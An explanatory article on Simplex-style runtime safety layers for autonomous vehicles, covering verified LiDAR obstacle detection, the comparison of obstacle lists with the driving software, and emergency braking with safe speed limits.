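# Separating a safety monitor from a mission planner: what a safety layer that can only check perception and brake can guarantee

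## Two layers in a self-driving vehicle

A self-driving vehicle depends on a large body of software, the mission layer, which turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking to take the vehicle to its destination. Some designs add a much smaller system, the safety layer, only to prevent collisions. It monitors the mission layer and can replace its command with another, such as an emergency stop. The safety layer is too small to drive the vehicle, but its size lets engineers analyse it far more thoroughly than the mission layer.

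### One obstacle, three stages

Suppose a car has broken down in the lane ahead. The mission layer responds in three stages. Perception turns raw data from cameras and from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, into a list of the objects around the vehicle, with their positions and usually their types. Planning uses that list to choose a path and a speed, either to stop behind the car or to pull out and pass it. Control converts the chosen path into steering angles, throttle and brake pressure.

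Any of these stages can fail. Perception may leave the car off the list (a missed obstacle), and planning will then treat the lane as empty and send the vehicle straight through it. Planning may pick a bad path even when the car is on the list, braking too late or pulling out into oncoming traffic. Control may execute a good path badly, so that the vehicle runs wide and clips the car's corner. An error in perception can spoil both later stages. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine in *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the part that decides what to do works from the perception results, and "there's no guarantee that those results are correct".

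*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveys fatal crashes involving automated control and lists four with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect something large in the vehicle's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer, and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a highway barrier). In the fourth, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. Bansal and colleagues caution that the behaviour they list did not necessarily cause each crash. The survey is good evidence that missed obstacles matter, but four crashes are too few to establish how often missed obstacles cause deaths compared with badly planned paths.

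### Why the large system resists proof

The obvious remedy would be to prove that perception never misses anything. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define verification as the activity that determines whether a system meets its requirements. Testing contributes to that, but a test covers one input, and a road supplies an endless variety of them. A formal proof covers every input in a specified set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the task in one line. Let $f$ be the function that the neural network computes, $X$ the set of admissible inputs and $\psi$ the property that the output should have. The verifier must then establish

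$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

In practice it searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output violates $\psi$. Showing that none exists proves the property.

For a perception network, the first difficulty is writing down $X$ and $\psi$. Ideally, $X$ would contain every image a camera might record on a road, and $\psi$ would require every obstacle in the scene to appear on the list. But nobody knows how to express "obstacle in the scene" as a condition on pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if we could say what correctness means for a network, we would probably no longer need the network.

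Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the classification stays the same for every image within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The proof covers only images near that one, and it takes a lot of computation. Bansal and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties of deep networks is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

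*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that compares verification tools on scalability and speed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points to safety proofs for learned controllers joined to a model of the machine they control, including one for an emergency braking system. Bansal and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call deep networks "inherently" unverifiable, though their conclusion still holds in practice for the whole chain from camera to steering. Zheng and colleagues write that complete verification of realistic learned pipelines "remains out of reach", and they recommend a safety mechanism that operates while the vehicle drives.

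### Simplex

That mechanism has a long history outside cars. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in the article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It leaves the complex component unproved and surrounds it with simple components that limit the effects of its errors.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers run a fast sorting program they cannot verify and keep a slow one they can, BubbleSort, as a backup. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program exceeds a time limit or returns a list that is out of order, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The output is correct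 whatever is wrong with the fast program, and would be even if a person sorting by hand replaced it.

Commands to a machine are harder to check than sorted lists, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the command might carry the system outside its stability margin. If it might, the switch rejects it. Otherwise the switch accepts it, giving it "the benefit of doubt". An accepted command may still be a poor one, but the system remains recoverable.

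Phan, Yang and colleagues describe the standard form in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. A baseline controller, certified in advance, can keep the machine inside a safe region. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine's state and hands control to the baseline controller if the machine could leave that region before the next check.

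Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The approach appeals to engineers because the proof concerns only the simple parts. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the proof does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it after each update to that controller.

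### Keeping the layers apart

None of this works if a fault in the complex program can also make the simple one fail. Sha therefore requires protection, meaning that faults in the complex, unverified program cannot corrupt the simple, verified one, and timeliness, meaning that the verified program always meets its deadlines.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a separation on a single chip. Their neural networks run under Linux in one domain, and the safety functions, including sensing and actuation, run in another. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into several, separates the two. They kept the neural networks apart because the software draws on large code bases and third-party libraries that attackers can target, and because graphics processors return results after widely varying delays.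 The fallback controller worked as intended in tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, but a road vehicle has far more sensors and software to divide between the domains.

### Why a car needs something different

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce this family of methods. The pilot was the main controller, and the automatic system was the trusted controller, which needed only those two maneuvers to save him.

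Driving has no simple fallback like BubbleSort, which does the whole job of the faster program, only more slowly. A trusted controller able to take over the driving would have to find the lane, follow it, interpret the surrounding traffic and choose a path through it. As Bansal and colleagues argue, it would replicate the software stack it was supposed to guard, including the neural networks that nobody can verify.

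The switch is also difficult to apply to a car. A Simplex decision module uses the state of the machine, and much of that state can be measured directly in a pendulum or an aircraft. In a car, the right decision may depend on whether something is standing in the road, and that information comes from the component whose reliability is in doubt. Simplex-style systems for driving exist. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes related methods that check a planned manoeuvre for collision risk, road boundaries and a feasible fallback before the vehicle executes it. Such a check offers little protection against a truck that is missing from the data it uses.

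### The reference design

Bansal and colleagues responded by giving the safety layer a smaller job. The team, which included Sha, came from the University of Illinois, Mercer University and the Technical University of Munich. They presented the design in 2022 as Synergistic Redundancy, later renamed it Perception Simplex, and published a journal version, *Perception simplex* (2024). The mission layer is Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and it only has to share its perception results. The safety layer runs a classical geometric algorithm on LiDAR data, compares the obstacles it finds with the mission layer's list, and brakes if a dangerous one is missing. It does not try to identify what the obstacles are.

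The last choice follows from the purpose of the separation. The University of Illinois' project page, *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that ordinary detection networks combine detecting an object with classifying it, so a classification error can lead to an error about whether the object exists. This is how the system came to disregard the pedestrian in the crash survey.

The safety layer does not depend on the mission layer's internals, so the design can stay in use when the driving software is replaced. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) paired an extended version with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model trained to turn camera and LiDAR input into driving commands. The isolation of the two layers from each other is less settled. The 2022 simulations ran both layers on one machine, and Bansal and colleagues assumed lossless, real-time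 communication between them, leaving physical separation to later work.

The safety layer in the reference design has no planner, so it cannot judge the mission layer's path. If the mission layer has detected the broken-down car and still steers badly, the safety layer by design does not intervene. It therefore cannot guarantee that the vehicle will avoid all collisions.

### What "guarantee" means

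In this field, a guarantee is a conclusion that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. The driver can be sure of not speeding by keeping the needle 5 miles per hour below the limit. If the error could be larger than 5, the driver could no longer be sure.

Phan and colleagues write $\langle p \rangle\, M\, \langle q \rangle$ (leaving out the timing) to mean that component $M$ ensures property $q$ as long as assumption $p$ holds. If a second component ensures $p$ unconditionally, the two together ensure $q$ unconditionally. Here $q$ might be "the vehicle stops before the obstacle" and $p$ "the brakes respond when commanded". Some assumptions can be passed from one component to another in this way until they are proved. Others, such as the air staying free of fog, concern the outside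 world, and no component can ensure them.

Crash statistics are a different kind of evidence from a formal guarantee. Quanta Magazine reports that the US road-safety regulator recorded nearly 400 crashes, with six deaths, involving vehicles with some form of automated control in the ten months to May 2022. That count includes crashes caused by missed obstacles, bad paths and failed brakes, and it doesn't depend on a theorem about any of them. But it covers only the vehicles and roads of those ten months, so it cannot rule out future crashes, and without the distance driven it does not give a crash rate. An excellent record does not show that a vehicle has a guarantee, and a vehicle might still crash despite a sound guarantee if the assumptions behind it fail, for example in rain.

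Bansal and colleagues state the main assumptions for the reference design and its successor in their 2026 paper: the sensors and brakes work, the obstacles are stationary, and the mission layer's only fault is a missed obstacle. If something else is wrong as well, the guarantee no longer applies, though the safety layer may still prevent the crash.

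## Checking that the planner has seen every obstacle

To catch an obstacle the planner has missed, the safety layer needs its own way of finding obstacles, and engineers need to know exactly when it works. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) first worked out the least a vehicle must know about an obstacle to avoid hitting it. They then proved which obstacles an existing LiDAR algorithm always finds, given their height and distance.

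### What the safety layer must know

Bansal and colleagues keep only two of the things a perception system can report about an object: the distance to its nearest point and a line on the road that the vehicle cannot cross without hitting the object.

If the algorithm underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the vehicle brakes early and loses some time. Overestimating the distance is more serious because the vehicle may start braking too late. No sensor is perfect, so the requirement sets a limit on the overestimate, and a later braking calculation can assume the error is always that large. In the test, the limit was 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance, or 1.1 m for an obstacle 20 m away.

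If a circle centred on the sensor grows until it touches the obstacle, the line is the tangent at that point, cut to the obstacle's width. Detections must cover most of the line (75% in the test), and the line moves with every new sensor reading. Height matters only for deciding whether the vehicle can pass underneath, as it can with an overhead road sign, so the calculation can use a flat map seen from above.

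Object type is missing from these requirements, and Bansal and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let $x_t$ be the vehicle's position at time $t$, $X$ the set of all positions, and $O_i$ the region that obstacle $i$ occupies. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ lies in the set $S$ and 0 if it does not. Checking the vehicle against $M$ obstacles one by one means multiplying $M$ indicators, and the product is 1 only if the vehicle is clear of all of them. But a point lies outside every region exactly when it lies outside their union:

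$$\prod_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}_{X\setminus O_i}(x_t)=\mathbf{1}_{X\setminus\bigcup_i O_i}(x_t).$$

The right-hand side needs only a single map of occupied space. The map doesn't have to distinguish a truck from a wall or separate one obstacle from the next.

The equation has to hold at every moment of the drive, including future ones. The present map is enough for stationary obstacles, but if obstacles move, some component has to predict which space they will occupy. An obstacle's type helps with that prediction, since a pedestrian may step into the road and a lamp post won't. Bansal and colleagues accept that classification helps with predicting motion and planning manoeuvres. Their argument is complete for stationary obstacles, and the braking guarantee already assumes that obstacles are stationary.

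### Telling road from obstacle

They chose Depth Clustering, an algorithm by Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss. It works on readings from a rotating LiDAR, which has a stack of lasers, each fixed at its own angle. As the LiDAR turns, it records successive columns of distances, with one distance per laser in each column. The main sensor in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recorded drives, has 64 lasers and sits 2.184 m above the ground.

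Depth Clustering goes up each column from the lowest beam and computes the slope of the line between each point and the one below it. Two points on a flat road give a slope of 0°. Two points on the back of a truck, one directly above the other, give 90°. If $R_r$ is the distance that beam $r$ measures and $\xi_r$ is the beam's angle below the horizontal, the slope is

$$\alpha_r=\operatorname{atan2}\bigl(|R_{r-1}\sin\xi_{r-1}-R_r\sin\xi_r|,\;|R_{r-1}\cos\xi_{r-1}-R_r\cos\xi_r|\bigr),$$

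where the first term is the difference in height between the two points, the second is the horizontal gap, and atan2 turns them into an angle.

The algorithm assumes that the lowest point in each column is on the road. When the slope jumps by more than a threshold $\alpha_{th}$ from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as obstacle points. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10°. Later steps group the obstacle points and draw a box around each group.

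The first step, ground removal, can remove an obstacle if the algorithm mistakes the obstacle's points for road. The proof is about this step.

### When detection is certain

Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, in which the road is flat, the obstacle stands upright on it, and the sensor measures distance exactly. Suppose the LiDAR is at height $H_L$ and the obstacle is at distance $D$. By the time beam $r$ has travelled that far, its height above the road is

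$$H_r(D)=H_L-D\tan\xi_r.$$

Let $r$ be the lowest beam that is still above the road at distance $D$, so that beam $r-1$ hits the road just in front of the obstacle. Depth Clustering detects an obstacle of height $h_o$ if and only if one of these conditions holds:

1. $H_r(D)\le h_o<H_{r+1}(D)$ and $\alpha_{th}<\operatorname{atan2}\!\left(H_r(D),\ \left|D-\dfrac{H_L}{\tan\xi_{r-1}}\right|\right)$
2. $h_o\ge H_{r+1}(D)$

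Condition 2 means that at least two beams hit the obstacle, which guarantees detection. The slope goes from 0° on the road to an angle $\alpha_r$ at the first hit, then to 90° at the second. The two changes total 90°, so one of them is at least 45°, far above the threshold. Condition 1 applies when only one beam hits, and detection then depends on the slope of the line from the last point on the road to that hit.

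The algorithm can miss an obstacle that only one beam hits. For example, suppose a sensor 2 m above a flat road has beams 0.4° apart, and an obstacle stands 20 m away. If the last beam to reach the road lands at 19 m, the next one hits the obstacle about 4 cm up. The slope between those two points is only 2°, so the algorithm takes it for road. The beam above that would hit about 18 cm up, so at this distance the algorithm misses an obstacle 15 cm tall but is certain to find one 20 cm tall.

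Bansal and colleagues then relax the simplifying assumptions and derive similar conditions for obstacles that lean, obstacles with a gap underneath, and roads that change slope. They also bound the effect of errors in measured distance. The algorithm detects a leaning surface as an obstacle only if it is steeper than the threshold. With the threshold at 10°, the algorithm treats any gentler ramp as road, whether or not the vehicle should drive on it.

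The minimum detectable height rises with distance, but unevenly, because an obstacle may catch a beam at one distance and slip between two beams a little further away. To get a usable rule, the team draws a straight line that never dips below the jagged curve. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, give the rule for the standard LiDAR of the LGSVL driving simulator, where $x$ is the distance and $y$ the obstacle's height, both in metres:

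$$y\ge 0.037x-0.034.$$

They take 0.75 m as the height of the back of a sedan. Detection is then certain up to

$$x=\frac{0.75+0.034}{0.037}\approx 21.2\ \text{m}.$$

Beyond 21.2 m the algorithm may still detect the car, but detection is not guaranteed. This distance also determines how fast the vehicle may safely drive.

A better sensor extends the guarantee to much greater distances. Under the simulator's rule, an obstacle half a metre tall is certain to be detected only within 14.4 m. For the 64-laser Waymo sensor, the minimum height for detection, before the straight-line fit, stays below half a metre out to 75 m. This holds for upright obstacles, obstacles leaning at 60°, and obstacles raised as far off the road as a sedan's body.

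### Conditions on the proof

The detectability model holds only under three constraints:

- **C1.** Every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns from the first surface it meets, strongly enough for the sensor to record it.
- **C2.** The obstacle is wide enough for the beams not to pass on either side of it. The Waymo sensor takes a reading every 0.136° as it turns, so the minimum width is about 18 cm at 75 m and less at shorter distances. The sensor would never detect a thin sheet seen edge-on.
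- **C3.** At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the roof-mounted Waymo sensor reaches the road 6.7 m away, so anything closer needs other sensors lower on the vehicle.

Engineers can satisfy C2 and C3 by choosing and placing sensors well, but C1 depends on the world outside the vehicle. Dust, smoke, rain and fog break it, as do extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.

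Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much range bad air costs. A beam's power falls exponentially with distance, at a rate set by an attenuation coefficient $\sigma$, and the sensor needs the same minimum power in any weather. The usable range therefore shrinks in proportion:

$$R_{\text{current}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{clear}}}{\sigma_{\text{current}}}\,R_{\text{clear}}.$$

With the team's typical values of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, a range of 100 m in clear air drops to 10 m in haze and 1 m in fog. The safety layer has to detect that the air has changed before it can adjust, and the team leaves this to existing methods for detecting degraded LiDAR readings.

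### Comparing the two lists

While the vehicle drives, the safety layer treats its own detections as the reference. For each obstacle it has found, it checks whether the mission layer's list contains objects that meet the distance and line requirements. If not, it records a missed obstacle.

Many missed obstacles are harmless, such as a car parked well off the road. The safety layer therefore works out where the vehicle and the obstacle could each be in the time the vehicle needs to stop. If those regions overlap, it brakes. Otherwise, it passes the information to the mission layer without braking, and the mission layer can examine that area again at higher resolution.

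The comparison only detects obstacles on the safety layer's list that are missing from the mission layer's list. An object that appears only on the mission layer's list raises no alarm, so the mission layer can still brake hard for something that isn't there. A phantom obstacle on the safety layer's own list can also cause needless braking.

The two layers also work at different speeds. In the team's simulations, the safety layer took 7 milliseconds on average to detect obstacles, while segmentation, one stage of the mission layer's perception, took 69. The safety layer may therefore report an obstacle as missed when the mission layer is about to find it. In one run, the vehicle moved off slowly with another car 50 m ahead in the next lane. The safety layer detected that car after about two seconds, before the mission layer did, and the vehicle's speed dipped briefly. The later version of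 the design limits the effect of brief phantom detections.

### The test on recorded drives

The proof concerns an idealised sensor, so Bansal and colleagues also ran Depth Clustering on real data. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from the Waymo dataset's 202 validation scenes. They kept the number small because they planned to inspect every apparent miss by hand. The scenes included city streets, highways and residential areas with pedestrians.

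| Stage | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled objects, excluding road signs | 98,224 |
| At least 6.7 m away, as C3 requires | 93,030 |
| Posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Automatically confirmed as detected | 7,402 |
| Inspected by hand | 163 |
| Judged to be real misses | 0 |

In 153 of the 163 inspected cases, the team concluded that the dataset's label was at fault because the labelled box was larger than the object or shifted to one side. In one example, the detection covered 73.5% of the labelled width, just under the required 75%, because the label extended beyond the vehicle. The other ten cases involved the same vehicle in consecutive frames. Depth Clustering had found it but split it into two boxes, one of which was too far away to count.

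These are reasonable judgements, but the people who made them had also analysed the algorithm, and they made them after the automatic check had failed. Nobody can overrule the comparison in a moving vehicle. If the mission layer's boxes differ from the safety layer's as often as the labels did, about 2% of dangerous obstacles would appear to have been missed even though both layers had seen them. These errors would cause needless braking rather than a crash.

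Zero misses among 7,565 obstacles is weaker evidence than it seems because the obstacles are not independent trials. A car that stays in view is counted again in every frame, and if the algorithm finds it in one frame, it will very likely find it in the next. If the trials were independent, the true miss rate would be below about 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence. Counting each of the 16 scenes as one trial instead, the algorithm could miss obstacles in as many as 17% of scenes at the same confidence level. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between those two figures.

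The selection also made the test easier. Clear weather largely satisfies C1, and removing everything closer than 6.7 m satisfies C3. The labelled classes were vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects, most of which stand well above the half-metre bound for this sensor. Bansal and colleagues call the result unsurprising for that reason. A plank or a lost tyre would have been a much harder test of the bound.

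The proof covers only ground removal, but the test covers all of Depth Clustering, including the later steps that group points and draw boxes. The ten split detections came from those later steps, and ground removal worked correctly each time. Because the comparison uses the finished boxes, the safety layer relies on those steps too, which have a good test record but no proof.

### What the check leaves out

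The detectability model makes one kind of perception error predictable. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) distinguishes two basic kinds, misdetection and measurement noise, and includes both in its analysis of the vehicle's control loop. The existence check deals with misdetection, and with noise only when it makes an obstacle seem too far away or in the wrong place.

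A mission layer can pass the check and still misclassify what is on the road. It may list an oncoming car in the right place but treat it as parked, or treat a pedestrian who is about to cross as one who is waiting. It may also classify a red light as green, and comparing obstacles will not reveal that mistake because the traffic light is not an obstacle in the vehicle's path.

To determine whether a missed obstacle is dangerous, the safety layer has to estimate where the obstacle could be by the time the vehicle stops, which depends on how fast the obstacle moves. Bansal and colleagues recommend assuming a high speed when no reliable measurement is available. This is cautious, but it leads to more braking because more missed obstacles count as dangerous.

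The minimal requirements also leave a gap by ignoring anything completely hidden behind something else, on the assumption that a vehicle that avoids a wall also avoids whatever is behind it. This works for traffic on the far side of a barrier, but not for a child who steps out from behind a parked van. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by shrinking the set of states the vehicle may enter whenever something blocks its view, as if a person might be there. Comparing lists of detected obstacles cannot replace this rule, because the rule responds to an obstacle that no sensor has detected.

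Their review also helps explain why the reference design checks only whether an obstacle exists. Zheng and colleagues find that methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar situations and errors of meaning depend heavily on testing. Detecting something solid 20 m ahead is a geometric problem, but predicting a lane change depends on a decision the other driver may not have made yet.

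### Whether a miss matters to the planner

A more basic objection to checking perception on its own is that a missed obstacle does no harm unless it changes what the vehicle does, and that depends on the planner. A check that ignores the planner may flag harmless errors and miss harmful ones.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often misses matter. They scored each missed object by the hardest braking it would have demanded while it was missing. If the gap to the object is $R$, the closing speed is $\Delta v$ and the vehicle takes $t_{\text{react}}$ to respond, the deceleration needed for an object moving at constant speed is

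$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t_{\text{react}})}.$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle approaching a stationary car at 15 m/s must brake at 1.5 m/s² to stop in time if the car is 80 m away, which is gentle braking. At 20 m it must brake at 7.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop. If the perception system misses the car, standard accuracy scores count the miss the same at either distance.

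Kaul and colleagues applied this measure to three detection systems on two public datasets, and scored phantom objects by the speed the vehicle would lose to needless braking. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they set for being critical. The system with the fewest phantom cars on one dataset, nuScenes, also missed the most real ones and had the highest total braking demand from misses. Good overall precision is therefore a poor guide to the errors that an existence check is meant to catch.

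Even these scores overstate the danger, because the test for a possible collision ignored lanes. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. The danger also depends on how the planner can respond. In one case, a detector missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required an emergency stop at 10 m/s², the maximum score, but with a free lane alongside, a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration would have been enough. Computing the scores requires correct labels for every object, so engineers can use them to study recorded drives but not to control a moving vehicle.

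Monitors that work during the drive must make the same distinction without labels. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor separately on missed objects and on misses that lead to a collision. Ideally, such a monitor would intervene only for misses that lead to a collision, because every needless intervention takes a working perception system out of use. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor for the perception system's function with one for anomalies. When either detects a safety risk, the vehicle can reconfigure itself or fall back to a restricted mode and carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

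Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, take the objection furthest by asking the planner directly. Their method adds an imaginary object to the scene and checks whether the planner's action changes. Write $\pi(S)$ for the action that planner $\pi$ chooses given the list of objects $S$, and $o_x$ for an imaginary object with position and motion $x$. The cases that matter are

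$$\mathcal{Z}(S)=\{x:\ \pi(S\cup\{o_x\})\ne\pi(S)\}.$$

The vehicle first scans the whole camera image at low resolution to save computation. It then uses high resolution only where an unseen object would change the action and around the detected objects that the current action depends on. If the new detections change the action, it repeats the process until the action stops changing.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the resulting action matches the one the planner would have chosen after examining the whole image at high resolution. The proof covers certain braking controllers and planners that pick from a fixed set of paths. It assumes that the detector gives the same results on part of an image as on the whole, and that the examined parts include every object that matters. Real images meet those conditions only approximately. In tests on three datasets, the actions matched in 97.5%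 to 98.7% of frames, while the method used about a quarter of the pixels. The method found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking and that the low-resolution scan had missed, depending on the dataset. It cannot be expected to find objects that the high-resolution detector would also miss, because that detector is its standard of correctness.

An unseen object matters to a braking controller if it lies in a corridor along the vehicle's path, about as long as the vehicle's stopping distance. The reference design checks much the same region, since it tests whether the vehicle and a missed obstacle could collide before the vehicle stops. It therefore already addresses part of the objection, but only for a planner whose sole response is to brake.

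The safety layer does not account for the other options open to the mission layer's planner, so it may brake for a missed obstacle that the planned path would have cleared anyway. Bansal and colleagues concede this when comparing their design with Certified Control, which checks the proposed action against sensor data and intervenes only when the fault affects that action. The advantage of their own check is that it does not depend on the planner's responses. Probing a neural-network planner would make the safety layer rely on the software it is meant to guard against, and Pham Cong and colleagues' proof does not extend to planners they can only test from outside.

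The objection is harder to answer when the check finds no fault. Suppose the comparison uses the 75% threshold from the Waymo test, and the mission layer's box covers only three quarters of the width of a broken-down car, leaving out a strip 45 cm across on a car 1.8 m wide. The error may do no harm if the vehicle brakes, because braking requires only the distance to the car's nearest point. But passing requires the position of the car's edge, so a vehicle that pulls out could hit the uncovered part of the car even though the safety layer recorded no missed obstacle.

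## What emergency braking can guarantee

In the reference design, the safety layer's only emergency response is to brake fully to a standstill. Bansal and colleagues worked out when it should brake and the highest speed at which the vehicle is certain to stop in time.

### The decision rule

The rule is a short loop, which they call Algorithm 1. It runs whenever either layer produces a new list of obstacles:

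1. Take the next obstacle on the safety layer's own list.
2. If the mission layer's list covers that obstacle, go back to step 1.
3. If it does not, test whether the vehicle and the obstacle could collide within the time the vehicle needs to stop. If they could, brake and leave the loop.
4. If no obstacle on the list has triggered the brakes, let the mission layer's command through.

A single dangerous obstacle is enough to stop the vehicle. Each new list restarts the loop, so a phantom obstacle that appears in only one LiDAR reading causes brief braking instead of a full stop. Braking also ends as soon as the mission layer lists the obstacle, even if the planned path still leads to a collision.

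If the mission layer never lists the obstacle, the vehicle can get stuck. In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the loop to an air taxi, which stops and hovers instead of braking. They accept that a lasting fault in the landing path would leave the aircraft hovering until a person intervened.

### Testing for a possible collision

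Without step 3, the vehicle would brake for every unlisted object in view. The test needs a time limit, because given long enough any two moving objects could meet. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, set the limit at the time the vehicle needs to stop. Let $v$ be its speed, $a$ its greatest acceleration or deceleration, and $L$ the delay between a sensor reading and the resulting brake command. The time to stop is

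$$T=\frac{v+aL}{a}+L=\frac{v}{a}+2L.$$

The term $aL$ accounts for the extra speed the vehicle must lose if it accelerates as hard as it can during the delay.

The test then computes where each object could be at every moment up to $T$. An object that starts at $x(0)$ and keeps its velocity $v(0)$ will be at $x(0)+v(0)t$ after time $t$. If it accelerates at up to $a$ in any direction, it will be at most $\tfrac12at^2$ from that point. Its existence region is the circle of that radius around that point, which contains every position the object's centre could have reached.

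The calculation measures the gap between the vehicle's circle and the obstacle's at small time steps. If the gap falls below a critical distance, the obstacle counts as dangerous. The critical distance is the greatest distance between the two centres at which the bodies could still touch, whichever way they face. For two ordinary cars, it is about 5 m, when they touch corner to corner.

Bansal and colleagues use 7.5 m/s² for $a$ and 0.1 seconds for $L$. At 15 m/s the vehicle then takes 2.2 seconds to stop, and by then its circle is centred 33 m ahead with a radius of 18 m. A parked car gets a circle of the same size because it might start moving. Any unlisted car within about 41 m of the centre of the vehicle's circle therefore counts as dangerous, even one 40 m off to the side.

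This is extremely cautious, since no parked car can accelerate sideways at 7.5 m/s², but the caution doesn't weaken the guarantee. At constant speed the vehicle would cover at least $v^2/a$ in time $T$, which is twice its braking distance, so the test flags any stationary obstacle straight ahead well before the last moment to brake. It does cause needless braking, mostly at higher speeds, because the radius grows with the square of the time to stop. In 24 recorded Waymo drives, the test flagged only 952 of 27,973 labelled objects.

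The rest of the design does not depend on this particular test. Bansal and colleagues note that engineers could replace it with any other deterministic model that assumes the worst case.

### The safe speed limit

Braking can prevent a collision only if the safety layer detects the obstacle early enough. The guaranteed detection distance is the shorter of the LiDAR's range in the current air conditions and the distance at which, according to the detectability model, an obstacle of a chosen height is certain to be detected. Subtracting a safety margin from this leaves the distance $D$ in which the vehicle has to stop.

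It first travels $vL$ at full speed, before the brakes come on. Constant deceleration $a$ then brings it to rest in a further $v^2/(2a)$. At the highest safe speed, the two add up to exactly $D$:

$$D=vL+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $v$, and its positive solution is the safe speed limit:

$$v_{\text{safe}}=-aL+\sqrt{a^2L^2+2aD}.$$

For the 0.75 m obstacle in the team's simulation, detection is certain within 21.19 m, and a margin of 0.1 m leaves $D=21.09$ m. With $a=7.5$ m/s² and $L=0.01$ s,

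$$v_{\text{safe}}=-0.075+\sqrt{0.0056+316.34}\approx17.71\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 64 km/h.

The vehicle has to stay within this limit even when the road looks empty. As Bansal and colleagues explain in the air-taxi paper, nothing can measure the distance to an undetected obstacle, so the calculation has to assume there is one just beyond the guaranteed range.

The table shows what happens to the limit when one input changes and the others keep the simulation's values.

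| Change | Safe speed limit |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.01 s | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 7.5 | 12.9 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Obstacle 0.3 m tall instead of 0.75 m | 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) |
| LiDAR range of 10 m instead of 100 m (haze) | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| LiDAR range of 1 m (fog) | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) |

A longer delay, weaker brakes and a lower obstacle together bring the limit down to 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. How small an obstacle the guarantee should cover is a policy choice, and covering smaller ones means every vehicle on the road has to drive more slowly.

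The 64-laser Waymo sensor has a range of 75 m for half-metre obstacles. With the other inputs unchanged, this longer range raises the maximum speed to about 33 m/s (120 km/h), which is fast enough for most motorways.

The 0.1 m margin looks too thin for a real car. The detectability model measures distance from the sensor, but the front bumper reaches the obstacle first. If the sensor sits on the roof 2 m behind the bumper, subtracting those 2 m from $D$ lowers the limit to 16.8 m/s.

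### Haze and fog

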